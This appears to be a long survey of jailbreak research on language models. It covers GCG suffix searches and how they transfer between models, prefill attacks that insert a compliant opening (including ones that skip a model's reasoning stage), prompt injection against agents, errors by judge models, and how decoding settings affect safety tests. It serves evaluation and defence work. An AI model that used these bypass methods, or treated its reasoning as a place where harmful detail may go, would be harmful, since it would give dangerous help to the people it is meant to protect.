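Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found real cases like target two. They plotted the loss of every text that GCG tried for one harmful request to Llama-2-7B-Chat and marked which ones worked under greedy decoding. Texts with lower loss were more likely to work, but some failed, and many with higher loss succeeded. In the low-loss failures, the first token had a much higher loss than the later ones, so the model began with a refusal and continued from there. *Don't Say No* (2024) likewise found that the text with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate, and suggests the same cause.

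Liao and Sun relate this to exposure bias, a mismatch between how a program scores text and how the model writes it. The program computes the second token's loss with the target's first token already in the prefix, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 show that the model would readily continue the opening once given the first token, even though it won't produce that token itself. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related training problem in which the correct earlier tokens make later ones easy to predict, and the crucial first decision gets too little signal. Shallow alignment would make targets of the second kind common, because it makes a compliant first word less likely but leaves the rest of the opening easy to predict.

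Under plain sampling, by contrast, the second text would produce its target about 27% of the time and the first about once in 9,500 tries, so the attacker would be right to prefer the second.

### An opening without a useful answer

Even a text that reliably produces the target opening may not get the attacker a harmful answer, because the search ignores how likely such an answer is after the opening. This hardly matters for the soup model, but if the recipe followed the opening with a probability of only 0.1, even a text that always produced the opening would get the recipe just one time in ten.

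Zhu and colleagues found that newer models behave more like this second case. They ran GCG with its standard target openings on four open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests and four runs for each. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. A failed reply might repeat the request in the opening and then stop, treat the request as a joke, or drift to another subject. The models generated replies by greedy decoding, and another language model judged them.

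| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The attack has similar success rates on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 but fails for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refuses at once, so the search usually fails to make it write the target opening. Gemma 2 rarely refuses outright. It often writes the target opening but then doesn't fulfil the harmful request, so a better search for the same opening would help little. When Zhu and colleagues allowed a longer added text, success doubled on Llama 2 but stayed between 9.5% and 16.5% on the three newer models.

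They also sorted the attacks by final loss. Texts with a lower loss led to fewer direct refusals, but incomplete and unfaithful replies replaced them, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. As a further check, they wrote the standard opening into the reply themselves, so no search was needed. This eliminated direct refusals, but the models still failed to give a useful harmful answer in most cases.

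In another test, the program wrote the whole prompt instead of adding to a readable request. Direct refusals became rare on three of the models and fell to 16.2% on Llama 3. The success rate rose to 42.1% on Llama 2 and 47.0% on Llama 3.1, but was 14.1% on Llama 3 and 7.4% on Gemma 2. The standard attack typically fails about 90% of the time on these models, but other forms of the attack can do much better on some of them.

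The objective's second fault, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that it uses the same rigid phrasing for every model. If the soup model naturally starts its helpful replies with "Chop", forcing it to start with a polite phrase instead makes the search needlessly hard. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, they report that changing the target openings, with the same search method, raised success on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%. Most of the failures on that model therefore came from a badly chosen objective and aren't evidence that the model is resistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models to avoid or recover from the standard openings, and conclude that such training doesn't carry over well to other openings.

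As with inserted openings, the measured success rates also depend on the judge. Zhu and colleagues read Gemma 2's replies themselves and found a success rate of about 10%, while a widely used automatic judge gave nearly 40%. Checking for refusal phrases can inflate the rate just as much. On the smallest model that Tan and colleagues attacked, such a check gave 93.3%, compared with 62.6% when GPT-4o was the judge. High rates from early studies may therefore include many replies that only began as the attacker wanted.

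### Searching without a request

*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) examines how hard the search is without the request. In what the paper calls the junking problem, the user's whole message is a meaningless sequence of tokens, and the program tries to find one that makes the model begin a particular harmful reply. The subject appears only in the target opening, so nothing in the initial message steers the model towards it.

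The search was deliberately simple. It makes random single-token changes, keeps those that lower the loss, and needs no gradients. The table gives the results for 50 target openings on four open-weight models. An evaluation is one measurement of the loss for one candidate sequence.

| Model | Success | Average evaluations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
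| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

The number of evaluations varied greatly between targets, with standard deviations of 28,000 to 35,000. Rando and Vaiter conclude that the problem is harder than a standard attack, because earlier work combined a similar random search with a carefully written prompt and reached 100% success on the same requests with far fewer evaluations. Meaningful text in the prompt apparently makes much of the search unnecessary.

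But the search was easier than the two-word example might suggest. The average loss fell close to zero on all four models, and most single-token changes near the end had little effect, so no one token was essential. Rando and Vaiter infer that the loss landscape isn't very complex. The program can get stuck on a short text, but with a long sequence there may usually be some single change that lowers the loss a little.

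The success rates need careful interpretation because Rando and Vaiter judged the replies from every stage of a search and kept the best one, so a single harmful reply among thousands counted as a success. They also acknowledge that a model can reproduce the opening perfectly and then refuse. All four models used greedy decoding and were several generations old.

Rando and Vaiter call the sequences "natural backdoors" that training created by accident, and cite the sequences' extremely low probability under the model as support. That evidence is weak, because almost any random sequence of tokens is extremely improbable. The low probability is more useful to a defender, who could filter out improbable messages before they reach the model.

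### Do the texts transfer between models?

GCG needs access to a model's parameters, which the developers of closed models don't release. An attacker could instead search on an open-weight model and use the resulting text on a closed one. Zou and colleagues tried this on 388 harmful requests, using texts they had optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight chat model.

| Added text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
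| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One text from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several texts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if at least one text worked, and for PaLM-2 each text was tried eight times. Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to the GPT models was high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. They also found that transfer improved early in the search and then declined, even though the loss on the original models kept falling. The later changes seem to have exploited peculiarities of those models.

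*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested the claim more widely, on 13 open-weight models, with a more varied set of requests and a trained classifier to judge the replies. It measured how much each text raised the rate of harmful replies under greedy decoding. When texts were optimised on the same models Zou and colleagues had used, they transferred to some models but not others. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

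Transfer failed even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Searching directly on the larger model raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, so the texts found there had little effect to transfer. The resistant models had all had preference training. Models trained to refuse using only examples were much easier to attack, although some of them refused ordinary harmful requests as reliably as the resistant models did.

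These findings are compatible with the earlier measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute that GCG reliably finds transferable texts, not that such texts exist.

Transfer may be so uneven partly because a search can stop as soon as the unwanted token leads on the model it is attacking. The text it finds may then be just strong enough for that model and too weak for another. Raising the compliant opening's score by 7 is just enough for the soup model, whose margin starts at −6.89. If a second model's margin starts at −8, the same rise leaves it at −1, and the model still refuses under greedy decoding, although it would comply about a quarter of the time under sampling. Tests that use greedy decoding can therefore record no transfer even when a text has had a large effect.

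This would also make transfer easier in one direction than the other, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a pattern. Texts optimised on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which was less strongly aligned, than texts optimised on Qwen did on Llama. Success also depended on the request and on the particular text.

Whether a text works on many requests is a separate question from whether it works on many models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 1,200 texts that GCG had found for Gemma2-2B, each for a single request. Most also worked on other requests to the same model, though the threshold for counting a text was only 2% of the requests tested, and the texts varied widely in strength.

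More recent evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases, while a method in which another language model writes and revises readable instructions succeeded in 45.2%. They attribute the difference to GCG's unstable search under a reasonable computing budget.

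The texts that GCG found on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5. The readable attacks, which the attacking model could revise after seeing GPT-5's responses, succeeded about 5% of the time. Agents differ as targets from chat models that refuse harmful requests, because the hidden instruction may ask for something harmless in itself. Still, the GCG result agrees with Meade and colleagues' finding that GCG's texts don't transfer reliably.

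## How often do inserted openings work on current models?

Inserted openings still work on nearly every open-weight model researchers have tried, whereas automated searches often fail on newer models. In the largest test, from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six developers, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Earlier tests, such as Qi and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 and Gemma, covered only a few models.

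Struppek and colleagues' main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 requests, which focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All are unambiguously harmful, so complying with any of them is a failure. For each request, the researchers prepared 115 openings, with five variants of each of 23 kinds.

The models then continued at their default sampling settings, so the effect doesn't depend on greedy decoding. The soup model would also usually produce the recipe under plain sampling once the compliant opening is in place.

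### What counts as a success

Two judge models evaluate each reply together with the request. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rates how much the reply would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as a success. Qwen3Guard only labels the reply harmful or not. In the main results, a reply counts as a success only if it is rated 4 or more and labeled harmful. The inserted opening is left out of the judges' input, so the attacker's words can't be scored as the model's.

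Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each, and report two success rates. The first is the rate for the most successful kind, where a request counts as a success if at least one of the five variants works. For the second, a request counts as a success if any of the 115 openings works.

The chance of at least one success in several tries can be high even when a single try rarely succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$.

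| Chance per try | At least one success in 5 tries | At least one success in 115 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 68.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 67.2% | over 99.9% |

The first row is close to the soup model with no inserted opening, which gives the recipe about once in a thousand tries. Someone who asked it 115 times would have an 11% chance of getting the recipe at least once.

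To allow for this, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without an inserted opening and divided the replies into 23 groups of five. On the base version of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, the most successful group contained a harmful reply for 33.5% of requests, and all 115 tries together did so for 92.2%. If every request had been equally easy, 115 tries would have succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. The actual figure was lower because the model rarely complied with some requests.

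The best single kind of inserted opening succeeded on 89.4% of requests to this model, and all kinds together succeeded on 100%. The openings added 56 percentage points by the first measure and only 8 by the second. The comparison at five tries is a much better measure of the opening's contribution when a model already complies with some plain requests.

The right measure for a real attacker depends on whether they can recognise a good answer. Running an open-weight model 115 times on one question takes little compute, but the attacker then has to pick out the useful reply, and someone who needs the model's help may not be able to.

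### Results on large models

Struppek and colleagues highlight six large, recent models. Without an inserted opening, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 83% of requests at least once in 115 tries.

The best single kind of opening succeeded on over 90% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and the instruction-following version of Qwen3-Next. It succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and about 32% of requests to the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. With all 115 openings allowed, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all of the models and 75% for the most resistant, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next.

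An attacker wouldn't know in advance which kind of inserted opening works best on a given model. Across the six models, the most successful kind worked on an average of 73.7% of requests, and one of the weaker kinds on 19.6%. A developer who tested only that weaker kind could easily conclude that most of these models were safe.

These rates are much higher than those from older studies, but this doesn't show that models have become easier to attack. The rates of around 50% that Wang and colleagues and Bach and colleagues found on Llama models are closer to the success rate of a single try. If each of five independent tries had a 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Real tries on the same request are less independent, but the number of tries alone could account for much of the difference.

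Models released since the study have done no better. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the testers wrote the start of its reply, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. They used the same short text for every request.

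Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, and even that is far too much for a home computer. But an attacker doesn't always need to run a model themselves. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own online service. The model refused every direct request, but gave harmful help on 99.6% of requests when they inserted an opening.

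All three studies come from FAR.AI, and Struppek and Pelrine worked on each. Other groups found the same effect on older models, so its existence isn't in doubt. But the rates near 100% on recent models would be more certain if another group had also measured them.

### Larger models

Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in many sizes, so its models can be compared to see whether larger ones recognise more easily that a reply has gone wrong. The table shows success rates on ClearHarm for openings placed at the start of the model's reasoning, counting only successes on which both judges agreed.

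| Parameters (billions) | No opening, best group of 5 | No opening, any of 115 | Best single kind of opening | Any of 115 openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 55.3% | 74.9% | 81.6% | 91.6% |
| 1.7 | 40.8% | 60.3% | 80.4% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 31.8% | 74.3% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 17.9% | 41.9% | 68.7% | 95.0% |
| 14 | 16.2% | 40.2% | 55.3% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 11.2% | 23.5% | 53.1% | 89.9% |
| 32 | 27.9% | 65.9% | 81.6% | 97.8% |

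The models with four billion parameters or more refuse plain requests much more reliably than the smallest one does, but with all 115 openings allowed, the attack success rate is at least 89.9% at every size. Struppek and colleagues found similar results in most of the other families and concluded that size alone doesn't make a model more robust. In one family of Qwen3 reasoning models, the larger versions were easier to attack.

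Their conclusion is based on the last column, where almost every figure is too close to 100% to show much difference between models. The figures for the best single kind vary more. They fall steadily from 81.6% to 53.1% as the models grow to 30 billion parameters, then return to 81.6% at 32 billion. Size may have some effect that the last column doesn't show, but the largest of the seven models is still as vulnerable as the smallest. Disagreement between the judges also lowers some of the middle figures.

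The 30-billion-parameter model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each token. Struppek and colleagues suggest that such designs may affect robustness and deserve more study. The design can't determine robustness by itself, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has it too. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time.

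### Reasoning models

With a reasoning model, an attacker can insert text in either the reasoning or the answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly inserted it at the start of the reasoning. When this succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, nearly all the harmful text appeared in the reasoning, and the model often refused in the answer.

These replies count as successes despite the final refusal because the reasoning already contained detailed help, usually in an orderly form such as a list of steps. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, since whoever runs it can read all of its output. A service that hid the reasoning would show users only the refusal, so these success rates wouldn't apply to it.

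The late refusals fit the idea of shallow alignment. A refusal apparently becomes likely again when the model starts its answer, even after pages of harmful reasoning, but by then anyone reading the reasoning has already seen the harmful content.

GPT-OSS-120B resisted this form of the attack best, with a success rate of 25% with all 115 openings allowed. It usually explained briefly why the request wasn't allowed, then refused. But when Struppek and colleagues used openings that skipped the reasoning stage, the rate rose to at least 99% on both sizes of GPT-OSS. The rate of over 90% for the best single kind of opening also comes from skipping this stage. The model's resistance seems to depend on considering the request first, much as Ma and colleagues' models relied on writing a decision before the answer.

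Skipping the reasoning was less straightforward on some newer models. Qwen3-Next and the 2507 version of Qwen3 largely ignored the attempt and reasoned anyway.

Struppek and colleagues then wrote openings for two particular models, using requests outside the test set to avoid tuning the attack to it. On GPT-OSS-120B, a tailored opening succeeded on 92.2% of requests with the reasoning stage still in use, and they say it took no extensive prompt engineering. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, tailoring raised the success rate from about 32% for the best general kind of opening to 54.8%, and a further change raised it to 83.8%. They see real progress in both models over earlier generations. However, resistance to a standard set of openings is a poor guide to how well a model will resist an attacker who has studied it.

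### Errors by the judges

The two judges often disagreed. On the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, the highest success rate for any kind of opening was 91.1% according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 98.3% according to Qwen3Guard, but 55.3% when both had to accept the same reply. If the separate rates had come from the same single reply to each request, both judges would have accepted at least 89.4% of the replies. They must often have accepted different replies to the same request, produced with different variants of an opening or different kinds of opening.

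On the same model, the judges agreed far more when the opening came after the reasoning stage, with best rates of 90.5% and 100% for the separate judges and 89.4% for both together. This is probably because the judges disagree about how to classify harmful reasoning followed by a refusal, although Struppek and colleagues don't test that explanation. If so, reasoning models look more resistant in the stricter results partly because such replies are hard to classify.

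Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to report a false success. If a model never complies but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies, then over 115 tries per request, the judge would report at least one success for 68.5% of requests. Requiring a second judge with the same error rate to agree would reduce this to about 1% if the two judges' mistakes were independent. Two language models could easily misjudge the same replies, so a second judge would probably help less than that.

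The tests without an opening give some idea of how large this problem is. Struppek and colleagues repeated the experiment on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests on subjects such as disinformation, illegal goods and violence. They tried each request 115 times without an opening on the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. At least one try succeeded for 15.0% of requests according to one judge, 24.3% according to the other and 5.4% according to both. Even if all the joint successes were mistakes, the two judges together wrongly flagged only about one reply in 2,000, assuming the mistakes were spread evenly over the requests.

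With openings inserted, the same model's rate was 80.8%, an increase too large for mistakes at that frequency to explain. The judges may make more mistakes on replies that follow an inserted opening, because those replies more often mix help with refusal. Struppek and colleagues read some of the replies themselves and found a few errors in each direction, which didn't appear to change the overall pattern.

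### How useful the harmful answers are

A reply that passes both judges could still be wrong. Struppek and colleagues didn't check the facts in the harmful answers, which would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expect most answers to be largely correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions.

That expectation is weaker for attacks that skip the reasoning stage. To see how openings affect a model's abilities, Struppek and colleagues used them on two harmless tests: MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of the mathematics problems. Almost every kind of opening that skipped its reasoning lowered that accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. On the science questions, where the model normally scores 70.3%, these openings lowered accuracy by an average of 14.8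 points. The tailored opening, which kept the reasoning, lowered accuracy by less than 5 points on each test.

For the Qwen3-Next models, most openings made little or no difference to accuracy on the mathematics problems, and accuracy on the science questions largely held up. The main losses on mathematics came from openings that broke up the text, which were also generally poor at producing harmful answers. Attackers therefore don't always have to make a model less capable to get it to comply, but on GPT-OSS the simplest way of getting nearly 100% compliance also made the model much worse at problems that require reasoning.

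Struppek and colleagues also compared inserted openings with a more drastic method, altering a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses. With five tries per request and no opening, the altered models gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests for GPT-OSS-120B, 91.6% for the instruction-following Qwen3-Next and 78.2% for its reasoning version. Since even an altered model can fall well short of 100%, a failed attack doesn't always mean that safety training worked. The answer may have been too vague to pass both judges.

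In a preliminary comparison, GPT-5.2 judged pairs of harmful answers on clarity, completeness and detail. Each pair had one answer from an altered model and one from the original model with an inserted opening. GPT-5.2 preferred the answer from the inserted opening in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but preferred the altered model's answer in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models. The pairs used only the best reply to each request, with longer replies favoured, so the comparison is weak evidence about a typical attempt.

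The requests were mostly general questions that needed little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues didn't test specialised technical problems, where a model has to work out an answer for particular conditions instead of recalling general information. They expect inserted openings to work there too, but say the success rate and the quality of the answers could differ.

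## Is greedy decoding safer than random sampling?

Greedy decoding removes the less likely outcome, so it is safer than sampling when a refusal is the most likely reply and more dangerous when a harmful continuation is.

Suppose a model's greedy answer to a request is a refusal, so a tester who looks only at that answer records the request as safe. If each random sample independently has a chance $q$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ samples is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is about 63%.

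Suppose the reply already has a harmful opening, and the model has a 2% chance of turning back to a refusal at each of the next 100 tokens. Under sampling, it turns back with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Greedy decoding stays on the path set by the opening, as in a greedy trap, because at every step some harmful token is more likely than a refusing one.

These calculated figures assume that the chances are constant and independent. That is sound for repeated samples of one request, since every sample starts from the same prefix with the same probabilities. It fails for an average over many requests. If the average is 1% because one request in a hundred always gets a harmful answer, then sampling every request 100 times will produce harmful answers to 1% of requests, not 63%. The assumption is much more doubtful for turning back within a reply, because each harmful token joins the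 prefix and can change the chance of turning back at the next token.

### One greedy answer against one sample

If a model can only refuse or comply, greedy decoding complies with every request for which compliance has a probability above one half. A single sample complies as often as the average probability over all the requests. Either rate can be higher:

| Chance of harm on ten requests | Harmful greedy answers | Harmful single samples |
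| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% on all ten | 0% | 30% |
| 70% on all ten | 100% | 70% |
| 2% on nine, 80% on one | 10% | 9.8% |

The last row may be closest to real models, which almost always refuse most plain requests but are less consistent on a few. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling would then barely change the average, but it would change which requests can fail.

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues drew attention to decoding settings by changing them to attack open-weight models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on four Llama 2 models, using the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct. The success rate of a single try changed little across settings for the 13-billion-parameter chat model, but rose more clearly with temperature for the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

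At higher temperatures, though, more requests had a detectable chance of producing a harmful answer. If a tester samples many times and keeps the most harmful answer, each of these requests can count as a success, and the reported rate becomes very high. Much of the apparent effect of changing the settings therefore comes from counting only the most harmful of many answers. This way of counting also raised the rates for inserted openings.

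### How much the settings matter

"Sampling" covers settings with very different risks. The soup model opens with a refusal with probability 0.98 and with a compliant phrase with probability 0.001. If we treat each opening as one token, and the remaining 0.019 as one more, the chance of a compliant opening is:

| Setting | Per answer | At least once in 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
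| Temperature 0.7 | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p sampling matches greedy decoding here because the refusal's probability alone exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so the program discards every other opening. If added text lowered that probability to 0.85, top-p sampling would no longer guarantee a refusal, because the program would keep at least one other opening.

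In tests on real models, more random sampling has generally produced more harmful answers. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) took 100 requests from each of four safety benchmarks and found that harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B became more common with more samples, a higher temperature or a higher top-p threshold. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found the same trend in reasoning models that had already received extra safety training. In those models, temperature had the largest effect, and the success rate on one set of difficult jailbreak prompts rose sharply once the temperature exceeded 0.8.

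However, a higher temperature can also make an answer too incoherent to be harmful. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Full compliance was lowest at 1.0 (3.0% of answers), and Larsen suggests incoherence as a possible reason. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with failures rising from about 5.5% at temperature 0. Its failures seem to include incoherent answers as well as harmful ones, which could explain part of the difference. In both studies, some answers failed even at temperature 0, so greedy decoding didn't make these models safe.

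A program can also combine the two methods. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) first generates a few tokens greedily to see whether the model is about to refuse. If it is, the program keeps that greedy opening so that a high temperature can't replace it. A few tokens are enough because refusals are so uniform. Of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests, 87 began with the same words. When the greedy answer was harmless but not a refusal, only 0.72% to 1.40% of samples at a temperature of 2.0 were harmful, depending on the model. The combination protects a refusal only if it is already the most likely opening, so it would not help against an adversarial prefix that had made a compliant opening the most likely one.

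### The case against greedy safety tests

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model only with greedy decoding creates an "illusion of robustness". They sort harmful requests into three groups. A request is robustly safe if the greedy answer and all eight random samples are safe. It is a concealed risk if the greedy answer is safe but at least one sample is harmful, and a deterministic failure if the greedy answer is harmful. The requests come from collections such as AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and include indirect versions that frame the same goal as part of a story.

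The table shows four of their seven models. The last column is the share of the eight-sample rate that a greedy test would miss.

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | Any of 8 samples harmful | Difference, in points | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 | 20% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% | 25 | 45% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% | 26 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 | 89% |

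These figures illustrate the argument, but they shouldn't be read as ordinary measurements and can't establish how large the effect is. The table's caption introduces its main finding with "In our simulations", and another table in the same paper refers to its "simulated values".

Taken at face value, the figures from Joshi and colleagues are less worrying than their conclusion that a larger share of the risk is hidden in more capable models. The difference between the two rates is almost the same for the last three models, and the share missed rises mainly because the greedy rate falls. DeepSeek-R1-Distill has the largest share missed but the lowest rate of harm by either measure.

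They also count failures in a way that cannot show sampling to be safer. They add the concealed risks to the deterministic failures to get the eight-sample rate, so every request with a harmful greedy answer also counts as a failure under sampling. In the example with a 2% chance of turning back, the greedy answer would always be harmful, but all eight samples would return to a refusal about 32% of the time. Some of their charts also treat one random sample as equivalent to a greedy answer. If the chance of harm is 2%, one sample is harmful 2% of the time, whereas the greedy answer is either always harmful or always safe.

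The basic point about rare answers doesn't depend on those simulations, because other researchers have measured it directly.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five safety-trained models, without any jailbreak. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0. A trained judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful.

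| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when tested with greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, their ranking depends on the number of samples. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples each.

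So many tries also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake, as in the tests of inserted openings, but Olmo's result suggests that such mistakes are rare. Even if every flag on Olmo were a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly across requests, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. The judge could still make more mistakes on other models' answers.

A popular service receives far more than 10,000 messages a day, though few attackers would send one request that many times by hand. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, which averages one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have none and others have several.

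### Estimating a rare probability with fewer samples

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct for the difference. They make this second model by altering the original's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, so that it refuses less. The estimate for one request is

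$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are answers from the altered model, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge rates $y_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction gives less weight to an answer that the altered model produces more often than the original does.

Suppose the soup model gives its recipe with a probability of about 0.001, and an altered version gives the same text with a probability of 0.5. Each recipe from the altered version has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of 500 answers will be recipes, so the estimate of the original probability is 250 × 0.002 / 500 = 0.001. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would see no recipe 61% of the time.

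The altered model's harmful answers have to resemble the original's. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model almost never gives, most estimates will miss it and be too low, while an occasional estimate will be far too high. The method reduces this problem by blending the two models' probabilities at each token, or by using the altered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. The program chooses the amount of alteration, the blend and the switching point by trying combinations on a tenth of the requests.

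Angell and colleagues' estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about rarer harm. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single messages to models that don't reason before answering.

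They then used it to study the effect of wording by having another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million for the original request to 19% for the most harmful of the 25 versions. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor predictor of the chance of harm when another user words the same request differently.

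Estimates for many wordings are more useful than an estimate for one. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of wordings whose chance of harm is at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new wordings exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated this probability from 30% of the rewritten requests and predicted the results for the rest well. They split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Predictions would be harder for a service facing entirely new requests.

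### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen measured how often a model changes its decision when only the randomness changes. Larsen ran 876 harmful requests on four models, five times at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 answers. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose answers received more than one label across the five runs.

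| Setting | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
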